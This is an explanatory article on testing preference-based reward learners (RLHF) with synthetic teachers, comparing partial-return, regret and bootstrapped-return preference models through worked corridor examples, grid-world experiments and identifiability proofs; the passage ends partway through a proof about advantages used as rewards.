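# Testing preference-based reward learners with synthetic teachers that do not judge by summed reward

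## Preference models, synthetic teachers and learners

Preference-based reward learning is a set of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step of an artificial agent's behaviour, from comparisons of that behaviour. A person views hundreds or thousands of pairs of short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one in each pair. An algorithm then searches for a reward function under which those choices would have been likely, and the agent trains to collect as much of that reward as it can. The approach is a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers also use to fine-tune chatbots.

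People are slow and expensive, and researchers can't directly check whether an algorithm has found a person's true reward function. They therefore often replace the person with a program, called a synthetic teacher. The researchers write a reward function, the ground-truth reward, which the program uses to label the pairs. The learning algorithm, or learner, never sees this function, and the researchers later use it to score the agent's behaviour. The teacher also needs a preference model, which is a rule that turns rewards into choices. The learner needs one too, because it has to infer rewards from choices. In most tests both use the same model, which favours the stretch with the larger summed reward. In a smaller body of work, the teacher uses a different model while the learner still assumes summed reward, or the reverse.

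### Reward, return and value

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent that acts in steps. At each step the agent takes an action $a$ in a state $s$, moves to a next state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$, and receives a reward $r(s,a,s')$. The process also has a distribution over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count. The return of a run is the discounted total, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one, and with $\gamma = 1$ it counts in full. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) sets $\gamma = 1$ unless otherwise stated and lets a task end in terminal states, after which all reward is zero. The formulas below follow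 that convention.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. The optimal state value $V^*(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ under an optimal policy. The optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes $a$ and behaves optimally afterwards. The optimal advantage $A^*(s,a)$ is the gap between them:

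$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\right], \quad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a), \quad A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The best action in a state has advantage zero. Any worse action has a negative advantage, equal in size to the expected return lost by taking it.

For example, a corridor has states 1, 2 and 3 in a row and a goal just beyond state 3, where the task ends. The agent can step right or left (a step left from state 1 leaves it where it is), and every step has a reward of −1. The optimal policy walks right, so the optimal state values are −3, −2 and −1 for states 1, 2 and 3, and 0 at the goal. A step left from state 3 has a reward of −1 and leads to state 2, whose value is −2, so its action value is −3. The value of state 3 is −1, so the step's advantage is −2. A step left from state 2 also has advantage −2, because either mistake adds two steps to the route, the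 step left and the step that undoes it. A step left from state 1 adds only one step, because the agent stays in place, so its advantage is −1.

### Three preference models

A segment $\sigma$ is a short run of states and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, \ldots, s_n$, with $n$ steps and $n+1$ states. The walk 1-2-3 is a segment of two steps. A preference model reduces each segment to one number, for which Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, use the term "segment statistic". Writing $f$ for that statistic, the probability that a judge prefers segment $\sigma_1$ to segment $\sigma_2$ is

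$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(f(\sigma_1) - f(\sigma_2)\big), \qquad \text{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of four gives 0.98. Many papers write the same probability as $e^{f(\sigma_1)} / (e^{f(\sigma_1)} + e^{f(\sigma_2)})$, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{f(\sigma_1)}$ turns one form into the other. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, while economists and psychologists call it the Luce–Shepard choice rule. The three preference models below share this form and differ only in the statistic $f$.

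The partial-return model uses the sum of the rewards inside the segment. The states in which the segment starts and ends make no difference of their own:

$$P_{\text{partial}}(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\Big)$$

Knox and colleagues proposed the regret model in their 2022 paper. Regret adds up the expected return that each action in the segment gave up, $\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$. A segment of optimal actions has regret zero and every other segment has positive regret. Low regret is good, so the two terms change places:

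$$P_{\text{regret}}(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big)$$

The bootstrapped-return model comes from Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. It adds to the partial return an estimate $V$ of the reward still to come from the segment's last state:

$$P_{\text{boot}}(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\Big[\sum_{\sigma_1} r + V(\text{end of } \sigma_1)\Big] - \Big[\sum_{\sigma_2} r + V(\text{end of } \sigma_2)\Big]\Big)$$

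Regret looks like the odd one out, since it is about decisions and the other two are about rewards. In a deterministic task, where each action in a state has exactly one outcome, the three are close relatives. There $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is simply $r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$, so one step has regret $V^*(s_t) - r_t - V^*(s_{t+1})$. Add up the steps, and every intermediate state value appears once with a plus and once with a minus and drops out. What remains is

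$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big)$$

Regret is the return the agent could have expected at the start of the segment, minus both the reward it collected along the way and the return it can still expect at the end. With discounting, $r_t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ and the end value by $\gamma^n$.

### The corridor under each model

The segment 1-2-3 moves toward the goal, while 3-2-1 moves away from it. Both take two steps, so both have a partial return of −2. The regret of 1-2-3 is −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0, and the regret of 3-2-1 is −1 − (−2 − 3) = 4. With $V^*$ as the estimate of future reward, their bootstrapped returns are −3 and −5, respectively.

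| Preference model | Score of 1-2-3 | Score of 3-2-1 | Probability of preferring 1-2-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 0.50 |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Bootstrapped return, with $V^*$ | −3 | −5 | 0.88 |

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, draw the same contrast with two segments on a grid that both have a partial return of −2 but have regrets of 4 and 0. They suspect that their readers will prefer the segment with zero regret, as the regret model predicts.

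The gap between 0.98 and 0.88 comes from the starting states. The agent that walked 3-2-1 began in a good state, one step from the goal, and ended in a bad one. Regret includes the values of both states, while bootstrapped return includes only the value of the end state. An appendix to the 2022 paper by Knox and colleagues gives a general formula for deterministic tasks, a weighted sum of the start value, the partial return and the end value. The weights are (0, 1, 0) for partial return, (0, 1, 1) for bootstrapped return with $V^*$, and (−1, 1, 1) for negated regret.

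The weights also show when the models must give the same preference probabilities. If two segments start in the same state, the start values cancel, so regret and bootstrapped return with $V^*$ give identical probabilities. If the segments end in the same state, bootstrapped return and partial return give identical probabilities. If they start in the same state and both run to the end of the task, all three models give identical probabilities, so an experiment that sampled only such pairs could not distinguish the three teachers.

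The short formula for regret can fail when transitions are random. Knox and colleagues give the example of buying a lottery ticket. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that a ticket costs 1 and pays 100 with probability 0.001, and that the task ends after the draw. Buying has an expected return of −0.9 and keeping the money has 0, so buying has a regret of 0.9 whether or not the ticket wins. But a segment with a winning ticket has a partial return of 99, so the short formula gives it a regret of −99, which is impossible because regret is a sum of losses that are never negative. In a task with random transitions, a regret teacher therefore has to compute the loss $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ at every step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the short formula with its sign reversed as a separate preference model called "change in expected return", which favors segments with good outcomes, including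 lucky ones.

Bootstrapped return also requires choosing an estimate $V$. For Marklund and Van Roy, $V$ reflects what the judge believes will happen next, and it may be wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) writes the model with $V^*$. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, use the expected return of the policy that produced the segments, with some bounded error, because a person may not know what an optimal policy would do. The choice affects the preference probabilities. Under a policy that steps left or right at random, states 1, 2 and 3 of the corridor are worth −12, −10 and −6, and the probability of preferring 1-2-3 rises from 0.88 to nearly 1.

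The amount of noise does too. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) includes a factor $\beta$ for the judge's rationality, which in the notation used above gives $\text{logistic}(\beta[f(\sigma_1) - f(\sigma_2)])$. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the labels become noiseless. Multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect, which is why many papers leave the factor out. At $\beta = 0.5$ a regret teacher prefers 1-2-3 over 3-2-1 with probability 0.88, the same probability as a bootstrapped-return teacher at $\beta = 1$. Distinguishing those two models therefore requires comparisons of other pairs. A partial-return teacher prefers 1-2-3 with probability 0.50 at any noise level.

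The corridor is also an easy way to check code for sign errors, which appear in the literature. The regret formula in *SP3O* has an extra minus sign before the advantages, and a teacher that followed it as printed would prefer the walk away from the goal with probability 0.98. The 2022 appendix by Knox and colleagues has a similar extra minus sign in its expected-return model (bootstrapped return with $V^*$). The surrounding text in both papers makes the intended meaning clear.

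### Fitting a reward function to the labels

A label is a pair of numbers $\mu = (\mu_1, \mu_2)$ attached to a pair of segments. It is (1, 0) if $\sigma_1$ won, (0, 1) if $\sigma_2$ won and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The learner looks for the reward function $\hat r$ that makes the whole set of labels most probable under its own preference model, which amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\mu)} \mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1 \mid \hat r)$$

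where the minus sign applies to both terms. If $\sigma_1$ won, the pair adds $-\log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r)$ to the loss, a small amount if the candidate reward function made that choice likely and a large one if it did not.

Suppose a teacher picks 1-2-3 over 3-2-1, and the learner's current candidate is the true reward of −1 per step. The learner's loss on that label is 0.02 under the regret model, 0.13 under bootstrapped return, and 0.69 under partial return, the same as for assigning each option a probability of one half. A learner that assumes partial return can reduce that loss only by abandoning the true reward function, for instance by giving steps to the right more reward than steps to the left.

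The loss is the same for every preference model, but the computation it requires differs considerably. With partial return, the learner sums the candidate reward function's rewards along each segment and adjusts them by gradient descent. With regret, it needs $V^*$ and $Q^*$ under the candidate, which change with every adjustment, so an exact fit requires solving the whole task again each time. Knox and colleagues avoided this in 2022 by preparing a set of policies in advance and approximating the optimal values with those of the best policy in the set. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return fits two functions together, $r$ and $V$. In a small task, $r$ is a table with one entry per state-action pair, and $V$ is a table with one entry per state.

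After fitting $\hat r$, the learner uses an ordinary planning or reinforcement-learning algorithm to find a policy, which the experimenter scores with the ground-truth reward. Some learners fit a policy directly to the labels, without fitting a reward function first. For example, *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* uses contrastive preference learning, which does this based on the regret model.

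### How summed reward became the usual assumption

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) popularized the partial return formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots and chose the better clip. The researchers assumed that the odds of a choice depended exponentially on a hidden reward summed over the clip, with a 10% chance of a random answer. They compared this model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who wins. They left out discounting but noted in a footnote that explicit discounting would also have been reasonable.

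According to Christiano and colleagues, Wilson and colleagues (2012) also asked for comparisons of short segments, but took the reward to be the distance from an unknown target policy. Akrour and colleagues (2012, 2014) compared whole trajectories. The choice of statistic hardly matters for whole trajectories, because all three models give the same preference between two complete runs from the same starting state in a deterministic task. The choice began to matter with the move to short clips. Christiano and colleagues could not reset their environments to a chosen state, so their clips generally began in different states, and they acknowledged that this makes comparisons harder to interpret.

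Their synthetic oracle used the same sum, answering each query with whichever segment had the higher true reward. On the simulated robots, they compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic ones. The oracle was a sensible baseline because they wanted to measure how much worse human labels perform than error-free ones, and they had used summed reward to define what it means for a reward function to generate preferences.

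The summed-reward assumption remains common. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) presents the summed-reward formula and the cross-entropy fit as the standard framework, and Assmus and colleagues report in August 2026 that most of the literature still assumes partial return. Regret has become more common, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* describes it as one of two mainstream models. The change may be slow partly because the best-known application, fine-tuning language models, mostly treats a response as a single decision. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the differences between preference models effectively disappear in that case. For longer segments, the human labels that Knox and colleagues collected in 2022 fit regret better than partial return.

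### Matched and mismatched tests

In a matched test, the teacher and learner use the same preference model. Knox and colleagues ran such tests in 2022 for partial return and for regret, training each model on labels it had generated to see how well it could do if people followed it perfectly. Some of their teachers gave noiseless labels, which always favour the segment with the better statistic, while the learner still assumed logistic noise. These tests still count as matched because the teacher and learner use the same statistic. Knox and colleagues argued that the difference in noise was acceptable because a learner can scale up its rewards until its probabilities are arbitrarily close to 0 and 1.

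In a mismatched test, the teacher and learner use different statistics, so the learner's preference model is misspecified, meaning it is not the model that produced the labels. The clearest case is the 2023 paper by Knox and colleagues, in which a regret teacher provides the labels and the learner assumes partial return. Marklund and Van Roy analyze all nine pairings of the three models theoretically, assuming unlimited labels. Either way, the experimenter knows the ground-truth reward and can still measure how much return is lost because of the wrong assumption.

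The direction of the mismatch matters, as the corridor example indicates. Suppose a regret teacher labels many copies of the pair 1-2-3 and 3-2-1. A partial-return learner given the true reward function has an average loss of 0.69 per label, while a perfect fit to those labels would have a loss of 0.09. If the roles are swapped, the partial-return teacher picks each segment half the time, but the regret learner, also given the true reward function, predicts that 1-2-3 will be preferred 98% of the time. Its average loss is 2.02, while a perfect fit would have a loss of 0.69. In both cases, training on the labels pushes the learner away from the true reward function, and on this pair the push is stronger when the learner assumes regret.

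## What a matched test can and cannot show

A learner may recover the wrong reward function because it has too few labels, because its optimiser finds a poor solution, because several reward functions fit the labels equally well, or because it assumes the wrong preference model. A matched test rules out the last of these by design, so its results can't show how much that mistake would affect the learned reward function. This reasoning comes from a standard result in statistics about fitting a model to data generated by a different process.

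### Where unlimited labels lead

Take a single pair of segments. The teacher prefers $\sigma_1$ with probability $p$, and the learner's current candidate reward function predicts a probability of $q$. Over many labels of this pair, the average cross-entropy loss per label is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)=H(p)+D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

with

$$H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

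$H(p)$ is the entropy of the teacher's labels, the loss that remains even if the learner predicts perfectly. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise. The learner cannot change the entropy, so it can lower the loss only by bringing $q$ closer to $p$. With many pairs, it minimises the average of their divergences, weighted by how often each pair appears.

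Halbert White proved the general result in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Econometrica, 1982). An estimate from a misspecified model still converges to a well-defined limit, but that limit may not be the right value of the quantity the researcher cares about. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) show that the limit is the member of the model family with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, provided that member is unique. Shalizi, reviewing White's later monograph, points out that this changes the meaning of consistency, because the estimate only has to approach the best available approximation. A reward learner can be consistent in this sense and still learn a reward function that produces bad behaviour.

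In a matched test with stochastic labels, the true reward function gives $q = p$ for every pair, so the divergence is zero and no candidate can do better. This holds for any preference model the experimenter chooses, provided the learner can represent the true reward function. With noiseless labels, a logistic learner can still bring the divergence arbitrarily close to zero by scaling up the true rewards.

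In a mismatched test, the true reward function usually has a positive divergence, and adding labels doesn't remove it. For the corridor pair 1-2-3 and 3-2-1, the divergence is 0.60 with a regret teacher and a partial-return learner, and 1.33 with the roles swapped.

Suppose the partial-return learner in the corridor allows only two rewards, $a$ for any step right and $b$ for any step left. The regret teacher prefers 1-2-3 to 3-2-1 with probability 0.98. It prefers 1-2-3 to 1-1-1, in which the agent steps left twice from state 1 and stays in place, with probability 0.88, because 1-1-1 has a regret of 2. The learner has to predict the same probability for both pairs, because each compares two steps right with two steps left. If the pairs appear equally often, its best prediction is the average, 0.93, which puts $a$ about 1.3 above $b$, even though the true rewards are both −1.

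The choice of pairs also affects this result. $a$ ends up 2 above $b$ if the experimenter shows only the pair with 3-2-1, and 1 above if the experimenter shows only the pair with 1-1-1. In a matched test, the true reward function fits every pair perfectly, so no choice of pairs can make another reward function fit better. A poor choice can still slow learning or leave several reward functions that fit equally well.

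A matched test is therefore useful for checking how many labels a learner needs, how well its optimiser works, and whether the labels contain enough information to determine good behaviour. But if a partial-return learner passes with a partial-return teacher, the result shows only that the learner works if people judge by partial return.

### The matched experiment in 100 grid worlds

Knox and colleagues randomly generated 100 versions of a delivery task for their 2022 matched tests of partial return and regret. In each version, a van moves one cell at a time across a grid until it reaches its destination or a cell that ends the task in failure. Grids were 5, 6 or 10 cells high and 3 to 15 wide. Each step on ordinary road subtracted one point, and some cells carried extra penalties while others gave a one-point bonus. Reaching the destination added up to 50 points, and failure subtracted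 5, 10 or 50 (the appendix lists these values the wrong way round, apparently by mistake). No move had a random outcome.

To make a segment, the researchers drew a starting cell and three actions at random. Each teacher labelled the same segment pairs, between 3 and 3,000 of them, either noiselessly or by sampling from its logistic probabilities. A logistic learner with the same preference model then fitted a reward function, and value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, computed the optimal policy for it. The researchers scored that policy with the ground-truth reward on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an optimal one gets 1, and counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. (Their printed formula divides by the optimal return alone. To give an optimal policy a score of 1 in general, it would have to divide by the gap between the optimal and the random return.)

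The table counts the worlds in which each learner was near-optimal. Knox and colleagues tested both kinds of labels but don't say which kind these counts come from.

| Labels | Both learners | Only regret | Only partial return | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 | 20 | 10 | 39 |
| 10 | 40 | 26 | 12 | 22 |
| 30 | 66 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| 100 | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| 300 | 83 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
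| 3,000 | 88 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

At 3,000 labels, the regret learner was near-optimal in 96 worlds and the partial-return learner in 91. The gap was wider with less data. The regret learner was near-optimal in 83 worlds with 30 labels, while the partial-return learner managed 80 with 100 labels and 86 with 300. In paired tests on the policies' returns, the regret learner did significantly better at the 5% level in 12 of 14 comparisons, which covered seven dataset sizes and two kinds of labels. Both exceptions were at three labels. The count of near-optimal worlds at 3,000 labels is weaker evidence than the returns, because the learners' results differed in only 11 worlds, and a split of 8 to 3 could easily be chance (sign test, p ≈ 0.23).

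The regret learner succeeded in 97 worlds with 300 labels and in 96 with 3,000, so its remaining failures probably have more to do with optimisation, approximation or the particular pairs drawn than with the number of labels. Knox and colleagues report that the regret learner's training loss tended to fall and then spike, and they kept the reward function with the lowest loss instead of the last one. They had tuned both learners on synthetic labels from one delivery task until each reached 100% accuracy. This is a sensible use of a matched test, because if a learner fails on labels generated by the preference model it assumes, changing the teacher won't fix the problem.

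The regret half of the experiment wasn't perfectly matched, either. The teacher computed regret from the true reward function, while the learner approximated optimal values with a prepared set of policies. Knox and colleagues deliberately left out any policy that was optimal for the true reward, because a practitioner would be unlikely to have one. The regret learner did better even though it had to approximate optimal values without such a policy.

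A matched test makes it hard to tell why one teacher-learner pair did better than the other, because both the teacher and the learner change between the two halves of the experiment. The gap could come from more informative labels, an easier fitting problem or both. Knox and colleagues call this kind of analysis normative, meaning that it concerns which preference model would be best for people to follow if they could choose. An engineer with labels from real people needs to know which learner suits those labels. In the crossed version of this experiment, each learner did best on labels from its own teacher, so the answer depends on how people judge.

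Segment length also matters. Knox and colleagues repeated the matched test in 30 similar worlds with segments of 1 to 20 steps. The partial-return learner improved as segments grew longer. The rank correlation between length and success (1 would mean that every increase in length helped) averaged 0.80 with noiseless labels and 0.51 with stochastic ones. For the regret learner, it averaged 0.25 with noiseless labels, which was not statistically significant, and 0.47 with stochastic ones, which was significant, though the researchers judged the effect small. With noiseless labels and 20-step segments, the two learners performed about equally well, so an experimenter who tested only long segments would have missed most of the difference between them.

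### Why regret labels are enough

Even with unlimited labels and a perfect optimiser, a learner may fail to find good behaviour, and a matched test can expose this problem. The true reward function always has zero divergence in a matched test, but other reward functions may too, and some of them may lead to different behaviour. The learner has no way to distinguish these from the true one.

Knox and colleagues define identifiability using a dataset in which the preference model labels every possible pair of segments of a given length infinitely many times. A model is identifiable if every combination of reward function and discount factor that minimises the loss on this dataset has the same set of optimal policies as the true combination. This must hold for any task and segment length. The definition doesn't require the learner to recover the exact rewards, because two reward functions with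 the same optimal policies are equally good for choosing actions.

They prove that the regret model meets this standard. Unlimited labels rank all the segments, and only optimal segments have zero regret, so the top group in the ranking contains exactly the optimal segments. The actions in that group include all the optimal actions in each state and no others, which determines the optimal policies. Any other reward function that produces the same ranking has the same top group, and so the same optimal policies.

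One-step segments are enough to show this in the corridor. The three steps to the right tie for first place, ahead of every step to the left. If a reward function made it better to walk left from state 2, that step would be in the top group, which would contradict the labels.

The proof requires only that the teacher choose the lower-regret segment more than half the time and be indifferent between segments with equal regret. It therefore covers noiseless labels as well as logistic ones. It doesn't cover the learner's approximations, and it assumes far more data than any experiment provides. For one 10-by-10 delivery task, Knox and colleagues counted nearly 30 million pairs of three-step segments, while their largest synthetic datasets had 3,000 pairs.

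### Noiseless partial-return labels

Partial return has no such guarantee, and Knox and colleagues identify three situations in which it can fail. For noiseless labels, they prove the failure using a choice between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action gives a reward of 0. The risky action gives either a positive reward or −10, each with probability one half, and the task then ends. If the positive reward is 11, the risky action has an expected reward of 0.5 and is optimal. If it is 9, the expected reward is −0.5 and the safe action is optimal.

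Whether the prize is 11 or 9, a noiseless partial-return teacher ranks the winning gamble above the safe action and the safe action above the losing gamble, because both prizes are more than 0. A learner that assumes the prize is 9 when it is really 11 fits every label but never takes a gamble that it should take. More labels don't help, because they repeat the same order.

| Prize | Optimal action | Noiseless partial-return labels | Noiseless regret labels |
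|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Risky | Win over safe, safe over loss | Win and loss tie, both over safe |
| 9 | Safe | Win over safe, safe over loss | Safe over both, win and loss tie |

A regret teacher judges the decision to gamble, so the outcome of a particular gamble does not affect its labels. With a prize of 11, the safe action has a regret of 0.5 and gambling has none, so the teacher prefers gambling. With a prize of 9, the teacher prefers the safe action because gambling now has a regret of 0.5 and the safe action has none. As with the lottery ticket, this requires the full definition of regret, since a teacher using the short formula would judge by outcomes.

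Utility theory, the study of rational choice under risk, distinguishes an ordinal ranking, which puts outcomes in order, from a cardinal scale, which also measures how far apart they are. Deciding whether to gamble requires a cardinal scale. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes this precise for complete trajectories. Preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories, determine returns up to a positive multiplier and an added constant, neither of which affects the choice between gambles. A noiseless ranking of single trajectories leaves returns at least as undetermined, and in some tasks more so.

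Logistic noise can, in principle, supply the missing information, because a stochastic partial-return teacher prefers the winning gamble to the safe action slightly more often when the prize is larger. But with rewards of this size, the teacher would choose the safe action about once in 60,000 comparisons when the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 when it is 9. The learner would need tens of thousands of labels of that one pair to tell the two prizes apart. If all the rewards were a tenth as large, the teacher would prefer the winning gamble 75% of the time with a prize of 1.1 and 71% of the time with a prize of 0.9, and on the order of a thousand labels would be enough.

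One objection to the theorem is that real people make errors, so noiseless labels may never occur. Knox and colleagues reply that researchers usually add noise to represent human error, and that it is undesirable for a learner to depend on those errors following an exact logistic curve. They also suspect that regret needs fewer labels because it makes better use of the signal in noisy labels. The 100-world experiment is consistent with this suspicion but doesn't isolate the cause.

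Noiseless partial return can also fail when the task has no randomness. In a simplified version of Knox and colleagues' second proof, an agent can end a task immediately for a reward of −10 or take a two-step detour. If each detour step has a reward of −4, the detour is better, with a total of −8. If each has a reward of −6, it is worse, with a total of −12. A noiseless teacher that compares single steps gives identical labels in both cases, since each detour step beats the −10 step and the detour steps tie with each other. Two-step segments would include the whole detour, so comparing them would show which option is better. But Knox and colleagues show that for any fixed segment length, there is a task with a detour one step longer than the segments.

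### Episodes of varying length and one-step segments

Noise doesn't help in tasks that can take a varying number of steps. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises the partial return of an $n$-step segment by $nc$. The difference in partial return between two segments of equal length stays the same, and so does the preference probability, but the optimal policy can change completely. In the corridor, adding 2 to every reward changes the reward per step from −1 to +1, and the agent now does best by staying away from the goal forever. Logistic partial-return labels on equal-length segments can't distinguish the two reward functions, no matter how many there are. Regret does change with the constant, because the optimal values change.

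In the slides *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks* (2023), Knox adds the condition that both segments in a pair have the same length and neither includes steps taken after the task has ended. Knox and colleagues encountered the problem in practice before they could fully explain it. A partial-return learner had done worse than a random policy on their first batch of human labels, so they studied its behaviour on synthetic ones. They suspected that the pairs gave no information about whether an extra step was good or bad. To fix this in their 100-world results, they included segments that end early and continue with zero-reward steps. Partial return does worse without these segments.

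A matched test can reveal this failure only in a task where episode length can vary. If every episode has the same length, adding a constant to the reward at each step changes every policy's return equally, so the optimal policies stay the same. Many researchers give their tasks fixed-length episodes, and Knox and colleagues suggest that they may do so partly because of the weakness of partial return. A partial-return learner could do well in a matched test with fixed-length episodes and then fail badly, with the same kind of teacher, in a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal.

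One-step segments have a different problem, which is that their partial-return labels do not depend on the discount factor $\gamma$. The discounted partial return of a segment is $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, which for one step is just the immediate reward. Suppose an agent can take 5 points now and stop, or take nothing now and 8 points on the next step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the later reward is worth 7.2 and waiting is better, while with $\gamma = 0.5$ it is worth 4 and the agent should take the 5 points. One-step partial-return labels are the same in both cases. Regret labels differ, because taking the 5 points has a regret of 2.2 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and zero when $\gamma = 0.5$.

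Most synthetic tests would miss this problem because the experimenter gives the learner the correct discount factor $\gamma$, as Knox and colleagues did in their reward-learning experiments. To expose the problem, an experimenter would have to let the learner choose $\gamma$ or give it a wrong value.

### A matched test with random outcomes

Knox and colleagues extended the risky-action example to larger worlds, using 5-by-5 grids with one safe cell worth 50 points and one, two or seven risky cells. Entering any of these cells ended the task, and a risky cell gave either a high or a low number of points, each with probability one half. Every other move subtracted one point. Each dataset had 3,000 pairs of three-step segments, and each learner again assumed its own teacher's preference model. They tried four combinations of point values, with 10 worlds for each. The table gives the proportion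 of worlds in which the learned policy was near-optimal.

| High / low payoff | Expected payoff of a risky cell | Regret, both kinds of labels | Partial return, noiseless | Partial return, stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −50 | −24.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 / −50 | 475 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 / −1 | 49.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 / −1,000 | −450 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The conditions in which partial return always succeeded were easy. With payoffs of 1 and −50, both outcomes are worse than the safe cell, so the learner needs only their order. With 100 and −1, a risky cell is worth 49.5 on average and the safe cell 50, so the van's choice hardly matters.

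The other two conditions require opposite behaviour. The van should seek out risky cells when their reward is 1,000 or −50, and avoid them when it is 100 or −1,000. Yet a noiseless partial-return teacher ranks three-step segments in the same order in both conditions. Segments that reach a high reward come first, followed by those that reach the safe cell, those that reach no end and those that reach a low reward. Within each group that reaches an end, segments that arrive sooner rank higher. The learner therefore has no information to distinguish the conditions, and its policy was not near-optimal in either.

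Stochastic labels did no better at distinguishing them, despite the scores of 0.0 and 1.0. Segments from different groups differ by at least 47 points, so a logistic teacher would reverse such a comparison less than once in $10^{20}$ labels. Within a group, segments differ by one or two points in both conditions. The labels are therefore practically the same again, and a learner that always avoided the risky cells would get the same scores. An experimenter who had tried only payoffs of 100 and −1,000 with stochastic labels could easily have concluded that partial return handles risk well.

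## Working out what a return-based learner recovers from regret labels

With unlimited labels, a learner ends up with the reward function whose predictions come closest to the teacher's probabilities. When a regret teacher supplies the labels and the learner assumes partial return, an experimenter can derive that reward function before running anything. Knox and colleagues did this in a 2023 paper and found that the learner recovers the teacher's optimal advantage function and uses it as if it were a reward function.

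### One formula for both models

Partial return and regret both add up one number per step. If $g(s,a,s')$ stands for that number, a single formula covers both models:

$$P_g(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} g - \sum_{\sigma_2} g\Big)$$

A partial-return teacher uses $g = r$. A regret teacher uses $g = A^*$, because negated regret is the sum of the optimal advantages. (Bootstrapped return doesn't generally fit this form, because it counts the value of the last state and of no other.)

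A learner that assumes partial return fits the function $g$ that makes the labels most probable and uses it as the reward estimate $\hat r$. The computation is the same whether the values of $g$ are rewards or advantages. If the labels come from a regret teacher, $g = A^*$ reproduces the teacher's probabilities exactly, so the divergence is zero and no other function can fit better.

In the corridor, a step right has an advantage of 0, a step left into the wall −1 and any other step left −2. The walk 1-2-3 scores 0, 3-2-1 scores −4 and 1-1-1 scores −2, so the regret teacher prefers 1-2-3 to 3-2-1 with probability 0.98 and to 1-1-1 with probability 0.88. The earlier learner, which had only one number for right and one for left, could not match both probabilities. A learner with a table that has a separate entry for each state and action can. The prediction therefore depends on how flexible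 the learner's reward function is, and Knox and colleagues used tables of this kind in their grid worlds.

### Why the best policies stay the same

Knox and colleagues prove that using exact advantages as rewards does no harm, although it looks like double counting. The advantage of an action already includes its effect on all later rewards, and a planning algorithm then sums the advantages over future steps. Let the new reward function be $\tilde r(s,a) = A^*(s,a)$, where $A^*$ is computed from the true reward.

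1. The best action in each state has an advantage of zero and all others have less, so $\max_a \tilde r(s,a) = 0$ in every state.
2. No step has a positive reward, so no policy can have a positive return. The new optimal values satisfy $\tilde V^*(s) \le 0$.
3. Every state offers an action with a reward of zero. An agent that always takes one has a return of exactly zero, so $\tilde V^*(s) \ge 0$. Together with step 2, this gives $\tilde V^*(s) = 0$ everywhere.
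4. The new action values are $\tilde Q^*(s,a) = \tilde r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde V^*(s')] = A^*(s,a) + 0$.
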